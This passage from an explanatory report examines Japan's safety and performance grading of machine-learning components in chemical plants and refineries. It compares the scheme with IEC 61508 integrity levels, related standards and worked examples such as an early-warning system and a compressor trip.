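Whether developers can meet the requirement also depends on how much they must guarantee. AIST asks for "a certain level of stability" without setting a minimum radius, so a team might satisfy the wording with a radius too small to matter in a plant. Even a large radius would show only that the model's answer stays the same within it, so the guarantee can also cover a wrong answer, such as mistaking a corroded pipe for a sound one.

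### Software and operation

Developers also need to check the conventional software around the model, including the program that trains it. AIST warns that tests may not reveal a bug in a training program, because the model can learn to compensate for the bug even as the model's quality declines. Developers also remain responsible for open-source software that comes without a warranty.

A model may behave differently on the plant's equipment than on the powerful computers used to train it, especially if developers compress it to fit. At Lv 1, developers consider such differences in advance. At Lv 2, they test the model in a simulated operating environment or confirm that it behaves consistently in the training and operating environments. At Lv 3, they test or formally verify its behaviour in the actual operating environment.

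After launch, the requirements depend on how the model learns. If developers retrain it separately, at Lv 2 they must test each new version on the original test data before installing it, which can reveal whether the update has broken something that used to work. At Lv 3, they also use data from operation and a regularly updated test set. If the model learns automatically while in use, at Lv 3 the system must check quality before applying each update and suspend updates if quality deteriorates too far.

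### When a level counts as met

The Liaison Council considers a level achieved when developers have either met each of its requirements or explained why it does not apply. For example, a component that never learns during operation does not need a mechanism for suspending automatic updates. Difficulty or expense would be a weaker excuse, since a requirement can be hard to meet and still apply. Strong results on one quality cannot make up for an unexplained gap in another.

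Each level's requirements are fixed, but the work needed to meet them varies. For the Liaison Council's early-warning system, meeting the Lv 1 requirement for dataset coverage means sampling normal operation thoroughly, and data from abnormal conditions are not mandatory. AIST also accepts techniques equivalent to those it lists. Some Lv 2 requirements, including the use of SIL 1 software, apply only "if possible", so two components at the same level may have taken quite different amounts of work.

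Reusing an existing model makes the requirements harder to meet, because the new developers may know little about its training data. For applications with relatively low requirements, AIST suggests treating the old data as unknown and focusing on tests designed for the new use. However, it considers such tests unlikely to be enough on their own and also recommends obtaining details of the old datasets.

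### Assessment sheets and tools

AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) provides six assessment sheets, which cover system requirements, system risks, AI requirements, datasets, the model, and the maintenance plan and its results. A team can use them to trace a danger identified at the start to the data and tests that address it.

The guide applies AIST's method to five invented products: a self-driving car, an inspection system for metal castings, a postcode reader, a house-price predictor and an automated guided vehicle. All five examples include business requirements, and all but the automated guided vehicle include the quality management steps. AIST issued a newer Japanese version in December 2023. Its wider project developed quality measures and a testbed for applying them. AIST published a technical supplement to the guideline in August 2024.

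Plant developers have a separate template for recording their assessments. According to a summary on the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's website, the 2021 revision added explanations to make the template easier to use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data quality management guidebook*, dated May 2026, includes an appendix on the guideline's fourth edition.

### Do higher levels lead to fewer dangerous errors?

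The sheets record what developers did, but they do not show that the work prevented errors. According to the abstract of *Safety quality management methods in the development of AI modules*, a conference paper on assessment sheets based on the guideline, the sheets help people share results, clarify orders, identify problems and improve quality. The abstract does not give error rates for different levels. The Reference Guide's examples cannot show whether the work prevents errors either, because AIST built those fictional systems to demonstrate the method.

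Some benefit is reasonable to expect, because a team that deliberately collects photographs of corroded pipes in the rain is more likely to notice that its model fails on them. But the findings on neuron coverage show that a plausible check can be only weakly related to the quality it is meant to improve.

To test whether a higher level leads developers to build components that miss fewer dangerous cases, an experiment could give several teams the same task and budget, assign them different levels at random, and count the dangerous cases their components miss on data the teams had not seen. A second comparison without the equal budget would show how much the extra work required by a higher level helps. These experiments would be fairer than comparing components already in use, which would not settle the question because those at Lv 3 tend to be used for more dangerous tasks and may also have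 more protection around them.

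## How the scheme works in refineries and chemical plants

The Liaison Council applies the scheme to five uses of machine learning. It chose three from maintenance and two from operation because plants mostly wanted machine learning for those activities at the time.

| Use | What the component does | Why a plant installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe wall thickness | Predicts the current thickness from the pipe's contents and flow | To replace pipes at the right time |
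| Pipe images | Judges from photographs whether a pipe needs a visual inspection | To reduce inspection work |
| Equipment deterioration | Predicts wear in individual parts weeks or months ahead | To replace parts at the right time |
| Early signs of abnormality | Warns of trouble between 20 minutes and a few days ahead | To avoid shutdowns caused by accidents |
| Operation optimisation | Proposes the best operating settings | To improve efficiency and product quality |

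For each use, the Council describes a typical system and lists what the system has to do well. The Council leaves the reader to assign the grades, because they depend on the plant.

### What an early-warning system has to do well

One power plant already monitored its equipment against upper and lower limits, but machines sometimes stopped before any reading crossed a limit. The plant's owner built a model that learned what normal operation looks like. The model displays how far current data depart from normal and which variables are responsible. In the Council's illustration, it detects trouble three days ahead. Restarting a plant after an unexpected stop is expensive even if there was no accident. With a warning, operators can shut down by the normal procedure and repair the fault.

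The Council turns these aims into four quality items.

| What operators need | What the component must do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection under varied plant conditions | Miss as few signs of abnormality as possible | Safety |
| The location and severity of the trouble, and the variables related to it | Make as few errors as possible about these | Safety |
| Enough time to prevent an accident | Detect the trouble by a set time | Safety |
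| Alerts that do not take too long to check | Keep false alarms below a certain level | Performance |

The plant's system engineers set the items and the grades, and a field manager reviews them. A vendor cannot do this alone, because the owner has to judge what a missed fault would do to the plant.

### Grading the early-warning component

Suppose a refinery installs such a system on a distillation unit. A risk analysis has confirmed that interlocks keep the unit safe, so the team can go straight to the safety table. The figures are invented.

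If the component misses a failing pump, an interlock stops the unit, nobody is hurt, and the repair costs 3 million yen. A late alert costs the same, and an alert that names the wrong pump wastes 1 million yen of work. All three cases belong in row III, for direct damage under 10 million yen. The operator compares each alert with conventional sensor data before acting, so the "human confirms" column applies. Each of the three safety items gets 0.2, and so does the component, because it takes the highest of the three.

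The refinery would like no more than two false alarms a day. This target is modest and isn't a condition of the contract, so the performance grade is 1. Safety grade 0.2 requires Lv 2 and performance grade 1 requires Lv 1, so the developers must meet the higher level, Lv 2.

The Liaison Council's illustration has a safety grade of 0.1 and reaches only Lv 1. The Council calls these grades tentative, and they don't fit the system it describes. The "human confirms" column has no 0.1, only an asterisk for severe harm, 0.2 for slight harm and 0 for no harm. An external safety mechanism could reduce 0.2 to 0.1, but the Council assumes this system has none.

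A safety grade of 0 would also lead to Lv 1 but would be hard to justify. The owner is buying the system to avoid costly restarts, so the team has to count indirect losses, and even a minor loss of profit gives a grade of 0.2. If the lost production is damage the company cannot ignore, the case moves to row II and the team needs a SIL assessment, which can only give a grade of 0.2 or 1.

The illustrated 0.1 would make sense if the alert counted as "information only". The two classes are hard to tell apart. The Council puts deterioration diagnosis in the "information only" class, although that component also makes a judgment and sends an alert for an engineer to follow up. Two teams could therefore give the same design different levels. A team that copied the illustration would skip Lv 2 work such as a systematic analysis of risks to the whole system.

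The owner may later want the system to shut down the unit by itself. The Council suggests that teams consider in advance how such a change would raise the grade. In this example, the grade for the same 3-million-yen fault would rise from 0.2 to an asterisk.

### Working with few records of abnormal states

Serious faults are rare, so a plant seldom has enough records of them to train a model. The Council's early-warning model therefore trains only on normal data and treats anything outside the normal range as a sign of trouble. These data must cover day and night, different seasons, and both steady and changing conditions.

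Gaps in the normal data can cause false alarms. If the data include no winter start-ups, the model may treat one as a fault. A hidden fault in the training data is more dangerous, because the model may learn that the fault is normal and later miss it. The Council therefore asks people with the right expertise to confirm that the "normal" data really are normal.

Testing still requires abnormal data. The Council combines the few real records with simulated faults, and tells developers to verify the simulator fully. It expects the model to recognise at least the recorded abnormalities and the clearly abnormal simulations. This test is weak when records are scarce. For example, a model that caught eight out of eight recorded abnormalities could still have a true miss rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

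Safety grade 0.2 also requires developers to plan the amount of data for each dangerous case. The Council's checklist does not explain how to apply this to a model that trains on no dangerous cases. The most sensible reading is that the plan should cover the test data.

Developers must also decide whether an alert needs an explanation. Some engineers argue that nobody can use a warning without knowing what caused the abnormality and how. The Council replies that finding correlations with unknown causes is part of what makes machine learning useful. It accepts such correlations if the user and vendor agree and safety is assured. However, an operator who cannot tell why an alert appeared will find it harder to check, and the safety grade depends on that check.

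After launch, even changes outside the monitored equipment can affect the model. Sunlight and wind have a particularly large effect at chemical plants, so removing a neighbouring structure may change the data. The Council calls for a new accuracy check and tuning after every major repair, and for regular checks as the equipment ages.

### Two designs that reduce the safety demand

Deterioration diagnosis predicts problems further in advance. At one plant, vibration sensors on an agitator, a machine that mixes the contents of a tank, used to give several weeks' warning of a failure. A machine-learning analysis found that the usual relationship between vibrations in the bearings and those in the reduction gear stopped holding several months before a failure. The owner uses this result only to plan maintenance and order parts, and a separate system keeps the agitator safe.

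The Council sets no safety items for this use and does not assess a safety grade, so the level depends only on performance. Performance covers how accurately and how early the component recognises deterioration. The Council warns that similar systems at other plants may need a safety grade.

The early-warning system also has interlocks behind it, yet it keeps its safety items, apparently because the owner installs it partly to prevent accidents. But the Council says that a team need not set safety items once it has confirmed, under the functional safety standards, that the independent systems are safe enough. An early-warning team could use this rule to treat missed faults as a performance matter, as the Council does for deterioration.

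Operation optimisation relies on a limit on the component's output. When a refinery switches to a different crude oil, about once every three days, an experienced operator spends around half a day adjusting more than ten settings at once, and a mistake can damage equipment. In the Council's example, the component proposes settings and the operator decides whether to use them, so it belongs in the "information only" class. An external safety mechanism monitors the proposals and the state of the equipment, and the plant keeps its separate emergency shutdown system.

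With these protections, the Council assumes that a SIL assessment assigns no SIL to the component and takes a safety grade between 0 and 0.2 from the table. For example, if a bad setting could cause 20 million yen of damage, the table gives 0.2 and the mechanism reduces it to 0.1. This reduction lowers the level the developers need to meet from Lv 2 to Lv 1 if the performance target is best-effort, but would not change it if the target is mandatory.

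If the mechanism and the operator reliably reject dangerous settings, the Council does not require developers to bring the rate at which the model proposes them close to zero. The model learns by trial and reward in a simulator, because real data from equipment running near its limits are hard to obtain. Some systems of this kind go into service untested and improve as they run, but the Council requires a test before operation begins.

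### ENEOS and other company examples

The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes seven real projects that cover all five uses. It gives each system's design and quality items but not its grades.

The refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks wanted automatic operation at least as efficient as that of experienced operators, even when the weather disturbed the process. Their component sends its settings straight to the plant, unlike the optimiser in the Council's general example. The companies set two safety items, which require the component to keep its settings within the range of safe operation and to detect when conditions are outside its training. The second item addresses one of the main weaknesses of machine learning, but the companies aimed only to reduce errors of this kind "to a certain level".

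For performance, the companies wanted to bring alarms caused by disturbances close to zero and keep a combined monetary measure of production and energy efficiency above a certain level. The Liaison Council reports that the efficiency target received performance grade 2 because it was demanding. This grade alone requires Lv 2. Although the component controls the plant directly, the safety grade could have raised the level only if a SIL assessment had assigned SIL 1.

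According to the Liaison Council, Mitsubishi Chemical and the technology company NEC built a component that classifies corrosion in photographs of places where pipes touch their supporting beams. The categories are A (needs a response), B (needs follow-up) and C (no problem). A maintenance engineer checks the A and B images, and inspectors continue their usual patrols in case the component misses something. The safety item is to minimise the number of A and B cases that the component labels C.

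If nobody checked the C results, they would directly affect maintenance. For a leak that causes 5 million yen of damage, the table's result would then change from 0.2 to an asterisk. The companies expected the system to reduce inspectors' work and to provide a second check alongside the patrols. These benefits partly conflict, because cancelling patrols reduces the human checking that justifies the lower grade.

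Yokogawa's example concerns catalysts, which lose effectiveness over time. The plant has to shut down to replace them, and predicting their condition lets engineers plan a shorter shutdown. Yokogawa set no safety items, so only the performance grade could determine the level.

The engineering companies JGC and Chiyoda classified similar requirements differently. For a system that predicts pipe corrosion, JGC treated the timing of alerts and the identification of causes as safety items. Chiyoda and Seibu Oil treated both as performance items in a system that detects equipment and process faults. Their choice may be reasonable if a late alert would only reduce production, but the consequences of a late alert then do not affect the safety grade. JGC's design also uses an existing corrosion formula as its external safety mechanism. This fits the idea of checking a model with conventional software,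 but the mechanism would lower the grade only if its design followed from a SIL assessment.

### Uptake since 2021

The latest edition of the plant guideline appears to be the second, from March 2021. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency said then that adoption had widened since the first edition four months earlier, but it gave no figures. The company examples show that developers can apply the guideline, but they are weak evidence that it spread, because seven of the nine companies had an employee on the committee that studied the assessment method, according to a member list from the agency. JGC's sister company was also represented.

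Besides the self-check for untried techniques, NITE's 2022 proposal covers systems with field results. For these, NITE assumed that applicants had already measured how often the system misjudged. Assessors would then examine matters such as how the applicant had made up for missing data on rare events. Applicants could use the guideline instead, but did not have to. NITE would not normally assess the performance of commercial AI software, which it considered the manufacturer's responsibility.

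*Views on Risk Avoidance of AI/ML*, by Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, presents a draft method for the nuclear industry based on the plant guideline. The method changes how developers set the safety grade because nuclear risks do not always match those in other industries. The guideline has therefore influenced work in another field, but the paper does not show that nuclear operators use the grades.

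AI now runs some plant units continuously. ENEOS has used the AI system it developed with Preferred Networks on a butadiene extraction unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2023, according to Assembly Line's *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*. In January 2024 the companies extended it to a crude oil distillation unit, where it monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, Indian Chemical News reported in *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024). That unit has as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the system as more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation.

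These results show that direct control by AI is practical, but they don't establish that the grades made it safe. ENEOS had applied the guideline to an automatic control system by 2021, so the guideline could plausibly have had some influence. An outsider would need the grades of the units now running, the protections around them and a record of their dangerous misjudgments to judge how much the guideline contributed.

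### Later guidelines for generative and multimodal AI

The plant guideline's quality items depend on someone eventually being able to tell whether an output was right, such as whether a pump needed repair. This is harder for generative AI, which produces text or other content. In April 2026, the AI Quality Management Initiative, a group hosted by AIST, published a casebook titled *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集*. It identifies defining clear criteria for text outputs as the biggest challenge in using language models. It also covers using another language model to judge the outputs. A plant that used this method to check safety advice would be checking one machine-learning model with another, which the plant guideline does not accept as an external safety mechanism.

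AIST issued a separate guideline for generative AI in 2025 and one for multimodal AI in May 2026. The multimodal guideline covers systems that take in images and text and respond mainly in text. According to a press release reproduced in Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans* (2026), it keeps graded levels but applies them to a system's ability to relate images and text. Developers decide which of the four levels their system needs, and that level determines what they do at each stage from planning to operation.

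As in the plant guideline, a required level determines the development work, but here the level describes an ability rather than the harm from a misjudgment or how binding a target is. The press release does not mention safety or performance grades. One of the guideline's three case studies covers image diagnosis of ageing infrastructure, which resembles the inspection of corroded pipes. A plant that used a multimodal model for such inspections could need a high level of ability even if a mistake would do little damage, so the new scale could not replace the safety grade.

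The Japan AI Safety Institute has also updated its general guide to evaluating AI safety, adding multimodal models in March 2025 and AI agents in July 2026. It added agents because they make decisions on their own and connect to outside systems, which creates new risks. The plant guideline has no special rules for linked AI systems. It has developers assess each one separately, even if one system's output is another's input.

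## How IEC 61508 sets an integrity level and where the combined scheme differs

An asterisk in the plant guideline's safety table leads either to a redesign or to a SIL assessment under IEC 61508. In that assessment, engineers start from a hazard, decide what protective action it needs, and only then consider the parts that carry it out. The Japanese guidelines start from one machine-learning component, so the two approaches can reach different conclusions about the same machine.

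### From a hazard to a SIL

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of the standard's third edition, sets out the order of work. Engineers define the equipment and its surroundings, analyse the hazards, and specify the safety functions and how dependable each one has to be. They divide the risk reduction among electronic safety systems and other measures, such as relief valves. They then specify, build and validate each electronic system, and control how people operate and modify it until it leaves service.

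The standard does not fix the SIL of any particular function or prescribe a method for finding it. Part 5 contains several example methods, which IEC (2026) describes as simplified illustrations rather than a definitive account. The basic calculation is:

required risk reduction = frequency of harm without the function ÷ tolerable frequency

Suppose a compressor could break up and throw fragments that permanently disable a worker. A safety function stops the compressor when its vibration indicates a failing part. Without that function, the compressor would break up about once in 20 years. A worker is near it 5% of the time and could not dodge the fragments. The injury would happen 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. If the company tolerates one such injury in 10,000 years, the function has to make the injury 25 times rarer, which is a SIL 1 requirement.

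A risk graph sets a SIL using categories, instead of estimates, for four parameters. Consequence is how bad the harm would be, from a slight injury to many deaths. Exposure is how much of the time people are in the danger zone. Possibility of avoidance is whether people could escape once something starts to go wrong. Demand rate is how often the dangerous event would happen without the safety function.

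A company has to calibrate the graph to the risk it tolerates. The table below shows an invented calibration for a permanent injury or a single death, again with a limit of one in 10,000 years. Exposure is "frequent" if it occurs more than 10% of the time, and escape is "possible" if at least nine people in ten would get away.

| Exposure | Escape | Event every 1 to 10 years | Every 10 to 100 years | Every 100 to 1,000 years |
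|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Almost impossible | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| Frequent | Possible | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | No SIL |
| Rare | Almost impossible | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | No SIL |
| Rare | Possible | SIL 1 | No SIL | No SIL |

The compressor has rare exposure, no escape and an event every 20 years, so the graph gives SIL 1, as the calculation did. Each category spans a factor of about ten, as does each SIL band, so changing one parameter by one category usually changes the result by one level. An event that would kill several people might raise every entry by one level.

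Now suppose a machine-learning model decides by itself when to stop the compressor, using vibration data. The next table changes one fact at a time and adds the safety grade the model would get under the plant guideline.

| Case | Risk reduction needed | SIL assessment | Plant safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 25 | SIL 1 | 1 |
| Somebody is always near the compressor | 500 | SIL 2 | Not allowed |
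| The compressor would break up every 2 years | 250 | SIL 2 | Not allowed |
| A loud rattle gives nine workers in ten time to leave | 2.5 | No SIL | 0.2 |

The plant guideline's safety table has an asterisk for all four cases because a disabling injury belongs in row I, and only the SIL assessment distinguishes between the cases.

### Allocation and evidence

When a function needs more risk reduction than one system can provide, engineers divide it among several. In the case where somebody is always near the compressor, engineers could add a conventional vibration trip that stops the machine at a fixed limit. If the trip reduces the risk by a factor of 100, the model has to contribute only a factor of 5, which is below SIL 1. The factors multiply only if the trip is independent of the model, with its own sensor and way of cutting the power.

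Engineers also divide each function's permitted failure probability among its parts. In the original case, a risk reduction of 25 allows a failure probability of 1/25, or 0.04. The function fails if the sensor, the logic or the circuit breaker fails, so their failure probabilities can total at most 0.04.

For random hardware failures, the usual approximation for a single part that engineers test at intervals is:

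average failure probability ≈ *λT*/2

Here *λ* is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and *T* is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between tests. A sensor with two such failures per million hours and a yearly test has a failure probability of about 0.009. Adding 0.013 for the breaker and 0.001 for the logic hardware brings the total to 0.023, which leaves 0.017 of the 0.04.

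Because the estimated failure rates may be wrong, the 2010 edition also limits the SIL according to the architecture, meaning how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are either safe or detected. For example, under the usual route, a complex device in which that share is between 60% and 90% can support only SIL 1 by itself, but two in parallel, either of which can perform the function, can support SIL 2.

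The remaining evidence concerns faults in specification and design. Systematic capability is a rating from SC 1 to SC 4 for how well developers have guarded a part against such faults. A part needs at least SC 1 for use in a SIL 1 function, SC 2 for a SIL 2 function, and so on. The standard grades software techniques by the systematic capability that the software needs, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page on the new Part 3 from the British standards body BSI.

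This rating is not based on a failure rate. IEC 61508 acknowledges that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows them to treat a function's failure target as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements.

### Point-by-point comparison

| | IEC 61508 | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the grade | A whole safety function | One machine-learning component |
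| Harm | Mainly to people and the environment | To people and property |
| Exposure and demand rate | Both can affect the SIL | Neither affects the table |
| Avoidance | Can the person in danger escape? | Can somebody catch the wrong output? |
| Average performance | No counterpart | Performance grade |
| Failure target | A range for each SIL | None for any level |
| Lowest grade with its own requirements | SIL 1 | Safety grade 0.1 or performance grade 1 |
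| Highest grade for a machine-learning component | Depends on the edition and the technology | Safety grade 1 at plants, 2 under AIST |

The two meanings of avoidance can lead to opposite results. Suppose a model releases steam through a vent without human approval, and a siren sounds for 30 seconds beforehand. Everyone nearby can walk away, so escape would count as possible in a risk graph. In the plant guideline's table, the siren makes no difference if the steam could cause serious burns, because escape counts only for scratches (row III′).

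In the compressor example, by contrast, requiring an engineer in the control room to approve the model's decisions would not change the avoidance parameter, because the worker beside the machine still could not dodge the fragments. An analyst could still count the engineer as a separate layer of protection, but only with evidence that the plant guideline's table does not require.

IEC 61508 also does not cover human reliability or the related human-factor requirements in detail, although the IEC notes that a person can be part of a safety-related system.

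The two schemes differ less on property damage than they appear to. IEC 61508 is mainly concerned with people and the environment, but companies may also use it to specify systems that protect equipment or products. The plant guideline, by contrast, places 100 million yen of damage in the same severity row as a death.

The performance grade has no equivalent in IEC 61508 because a SIL limits only dangerous failures. A function that stopped the compressor every day for no reason could meet its failure target while badly reducing the plant's output. Hardware failures that cause unnecessary stops count as safe, so they can help a device pass the architecture rules. Companies usually want to limit such stops, but they have to set that requirement separately, whereas the Japanese scheme includes it in the same level.

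The scopes also differ after installation. The Liaison Council excludes harm from changes that a plant makes to its equipment or procedures once a component has proved reliable, such as cancelling inspection patrols, and tells owners to handle these changes through change management. IEC 61508 includes modification in its lifecycle, so a plant that follows the standard has to consider how such changes affect its safety functions.

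### What safety grade 1 corresponds to

Both guidelines align safety grade 1 with SIL 1 and give priority to a SIL assessment over their own tables. A SIL, however, belongs to a whole safety function. IEC allows engineers to apply the standard to part of a function, but notes that this doesn't give the part a final SIL. When suppliers advertise a "SIL 2 sensor", they mean one that is suitable for a SIL 2 function, provided the rest of the function is good enough too.

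The combined level is closer to what IEC 61508 calls systematic capability. Both apply to a part and set how rigorously its developers must work, and neither is a measured failure rate. However, developers determine systematic capability only from the safety function, while a contract can raise the combined level.

Meeting the requirements for safety grade 1 cannot establish SIL 1. The requirements cover data, training, testing and the software around the model, but they don't include calculating sensor or breaker failures or limiting the hardware architecture. IEC 61508 also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the work, whereas in the plant guideline's early-warning example a field manager reviews the grades.

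The standard and the guidelines also differ on combining parts. Under the 2010 edition, two sufficiently independent parts rated SC 1 can together support SC 2, whatever their technology. The plant guideline does not allow this for two machine-learning models.

### AI in the 2010 edition

Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists software techniques in tables and rates them for each SIL. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points to an entry for "artificial intelligence / fault correction", which the standard does not recommend at SIL 2, 3 or 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same rating. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it in their safety planning and the assessor agrees.

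The entry reflects an older idea of AI. According to the description Braband and Schäbe quote from Part 7, AI can help forecast and correct faults because developers may derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This description fits a program of explicit rules, but not a model that learns from photographs of corrosion.

Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry concerns AI that reacts to faults in the control system and, by doing so, would make the system unpredictable. A model that performs the control task itself would be a feature of the system. On this reading, the entry does not count against a model that monitors a compressor's vibration.

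The wording supports their reading, but the reading helps developers only a little, because it removes an objection but doesn't establish which techniques would make such a model acceptable. The standard also still requires predictable behaviour. The 2010 edition's negative rating and the plant guideline's ban on machine learning both start at SIL 2.

### What the third edition changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 covers AI through software technology classes, which group AI software by how readily developers can apply existing safety standards to it. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard covers class I, and also class II if developers meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety systems. Part 4 will define the classes (IEC, 2025).

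The drafts differed on whether the standard covers class III software. The Part 1 draft excludes it, but the Part 3 scope that BSI reproduces includes it. Under the Part 1 draft, the SIL concept can still apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A computer could therefore meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 while running a model that the standard gives developers no way to qualify.

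Little else in the standard deals with AI. The 2025 draft of Part 3 limits its AI requirements to pointing readers, in its scope, to outside guidance (IEC, 2025). Taken literally, this would remove the entry on AI fault correction, although the corresponding description in Part 7 isn't on the published list of changes to that part. Relying on outside guidance lets the committees update the AI requirements without reopening IEC 61508, but a developer who reads only the main standard won't learn how to build a model.

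The annex on data-driven systems in the new Part 3 appears to be about software that engineers configure with data, not about training data, so its title could mislead readers. This interpretation is based on the draft's headings, which cover systems with few configurable parameters and systems with many.

An earlier document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives developers more help with the reasoning. Its annex on applying IEC 61508-3 to AI explains that compatibility with safety requirements is easier to show when a model reflects a known scientific relationship. If the underlying behaviour is too complex for a scientific model, the AI model may be neither transparent nor complete, and compatibility is hard to show. By this reasoning, compatibility should be easier to show for a model that analyses the vibration of a simple rotating part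 than for one that detects rust in photographs.

In early December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still the published version. Voting on the final draft of Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), as did voting on Parts 2, 3, 5 and 7. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

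The new edition seems to make only minor changes to SIL determination. IEC lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts as significant changes to Part 5. The edition matters more for the plant guideline's ban on SIL 2, which the Liaison Council expected to revisit.

### Giving the model a share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that engineers can determine the SIL of an AI control system as they would for any other system. In the hazard analysis, they treat the control system as a black box and consider only what happens if it behaves wrongly.

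AI systems can still need a SIL. Braband and Schäbe expect both an autonomous vehicle and a nursing robot that carries patients to need one. They would normally assign no SIL to an assistance system if a human can always override it. The plant guideline is stricter, because it requires an assessment even when a person confirms decisions that could cause serious injury.

Their main proposal is that, once the SIL is known, engineers should reserve part of the function's allowed probability of dangerous random failure for the model. They regard machine learning as statistical fitting, like drawing a line through points on a graph, and conclude that a trained model always has some probability of error. At SIL 1, where the failure probability must not exceed 0.1, they suggest 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm.

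Braband and Schäbe illustrate the calculation with a classifier that sorts objects by a single measurement. Applied to pipes, it might report a pipe as thin if a reading is at or below a threshold *z*. If readings of thin pipes follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the probability of passing a thin pipe as sound is:

*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Developers do not know *m* and *σ* exactly, so they estimate them from sample pipes and use the upper confidence limit of each. If each limit has a probability *γ* of being too low, the model uses *α* + 2*γ* of the budget. Braband and Schäbe choose *α* = 0.025 and *γ* = 0.0125, which add up to 0.05.

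Suppose thin pipes give readings with a mean of 4 mm and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If developers knew these figures for certain, a threshold of 4.98 mm would give *α* = 0.025. If they estimated the figures from 30 pipes, the confidence limits would raise the threshold to about 5.6 mm, compared with about 5.03 mm for 3,000 pipes. A team with little data can still meet the safety budget, but it has to send more sound pipes for inspection.

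The calculation depends on knowing that the readings are normally distributed, which is why Braband and Schäbe call their example academic. They also require developers to justify that the training data are representative, detect outliers and analyse the model in depth, which becomes harder as models become more flexible. They pose a harder problem as a research challenge, using labelled points in two dimensions rather than the thousands in a photograph. They ask what checkable assumptions would let anyone make a safety argument for a classifier without knowing where the points came from.

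They allow this analysis to be skipped if the AI has no critical consequences, or if a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks harmful ones. In the second case, the conventional system takes full responsibility for safety. The plant guideline's external safety mechanism works in much the same way but lowers the safety grade by only one step.

### The case for a component grade

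Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that treating a model's errors as random departs from the usual view of software in IEC 61508. The treatment is defensible in one respect, because dangerous vibration patterns occur unpredictably and so the model's misses have a frequency in operation, even though the model may always give the same answer to the same pattern. That frequency is meaningful as long as future patterns resemble those used to estimate it.

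The analogy with hardware does not hold when engineers duplicate the model. Two sensors that each fail independently 5% of the time would fail together 0.25% of the time. But two copies of a model that misses 5% of failing parts would still miss 5% if they received the same data. An ordinary redundancy calculation using the model's error rate would therefore make the function look 20 times safer than it is.

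The main practical advantage of a component grade is that it does not require an error probability, which developers of a new model can rarely estimate. The grade also covers components that need no SIL, as in most of the plant guideline's examples.

But the grade cannot replace the budget when a model forms part of a SIL function. The compressor's hardware left a failure probability of 0.017 for the model, so the model may miss at most 17 in every 1,000 impending break-ups. An engineer cannot tell from the developers' meeting every Lv 3 requirement whether the model misses 10 or 100. If it misses 100, the whole function has a failure probability of about 0.12, which is too high even for SIL 1.

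For a SIL 1 function, it makes sense to use both the development requirements, to reduce systematic errors, and a share of the failure budget, to limit those that remain. If nobody can support the model's share with evidence, the engineer should count no risk reduction from the model and assign the whole safety function to conventional equipment. The grade is more useful for a component that only helps to plan maintenance behind such equipment, because there is no failure budget to divide but the developers still need to know how much work to do.

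## Other schemes that combine two gradings

Severity alone rarely determines how carefully engineers must build a component, and several schemes outside Japan also combine it with a second rating. ISO and the IEC rate how well existing standards fit an AI technology, and a group of Canadian researchers rates the difficulty of the task. The US military rates how much control the software has, and carmakers combine three ratings rather than two.

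The compressor from the previous section can serve as a test case. It would break up about once in 20 years, a worker is nearby 5% of the time, and the safety function needs SIL 1. Suppose a machine-learning model raises an alarm when vibration data suggest a failing part. An operator compares the alarm with a conventional vibration display and then stops the compressor. If nobody stops it, the worker could lose an arm to flying fragments. The owner would like no more than two false alarms a day, but the contract doesn't require it.

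Under the plant guideline, the model again gets safety grade 1, which requires Lv 3. The operator's check does not lower this requirement when the injury is this severe, and the performance grade of 1 does not change it.

### Technology class and usage level in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, includes an example classification with two axes, technology class and usage level. The technology class depends on how far developers can rely on existing functional safety standards, which are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, developers also need additional methods, which they can identify. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. The usage level depends on what the AI does for the safety function.

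| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
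| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

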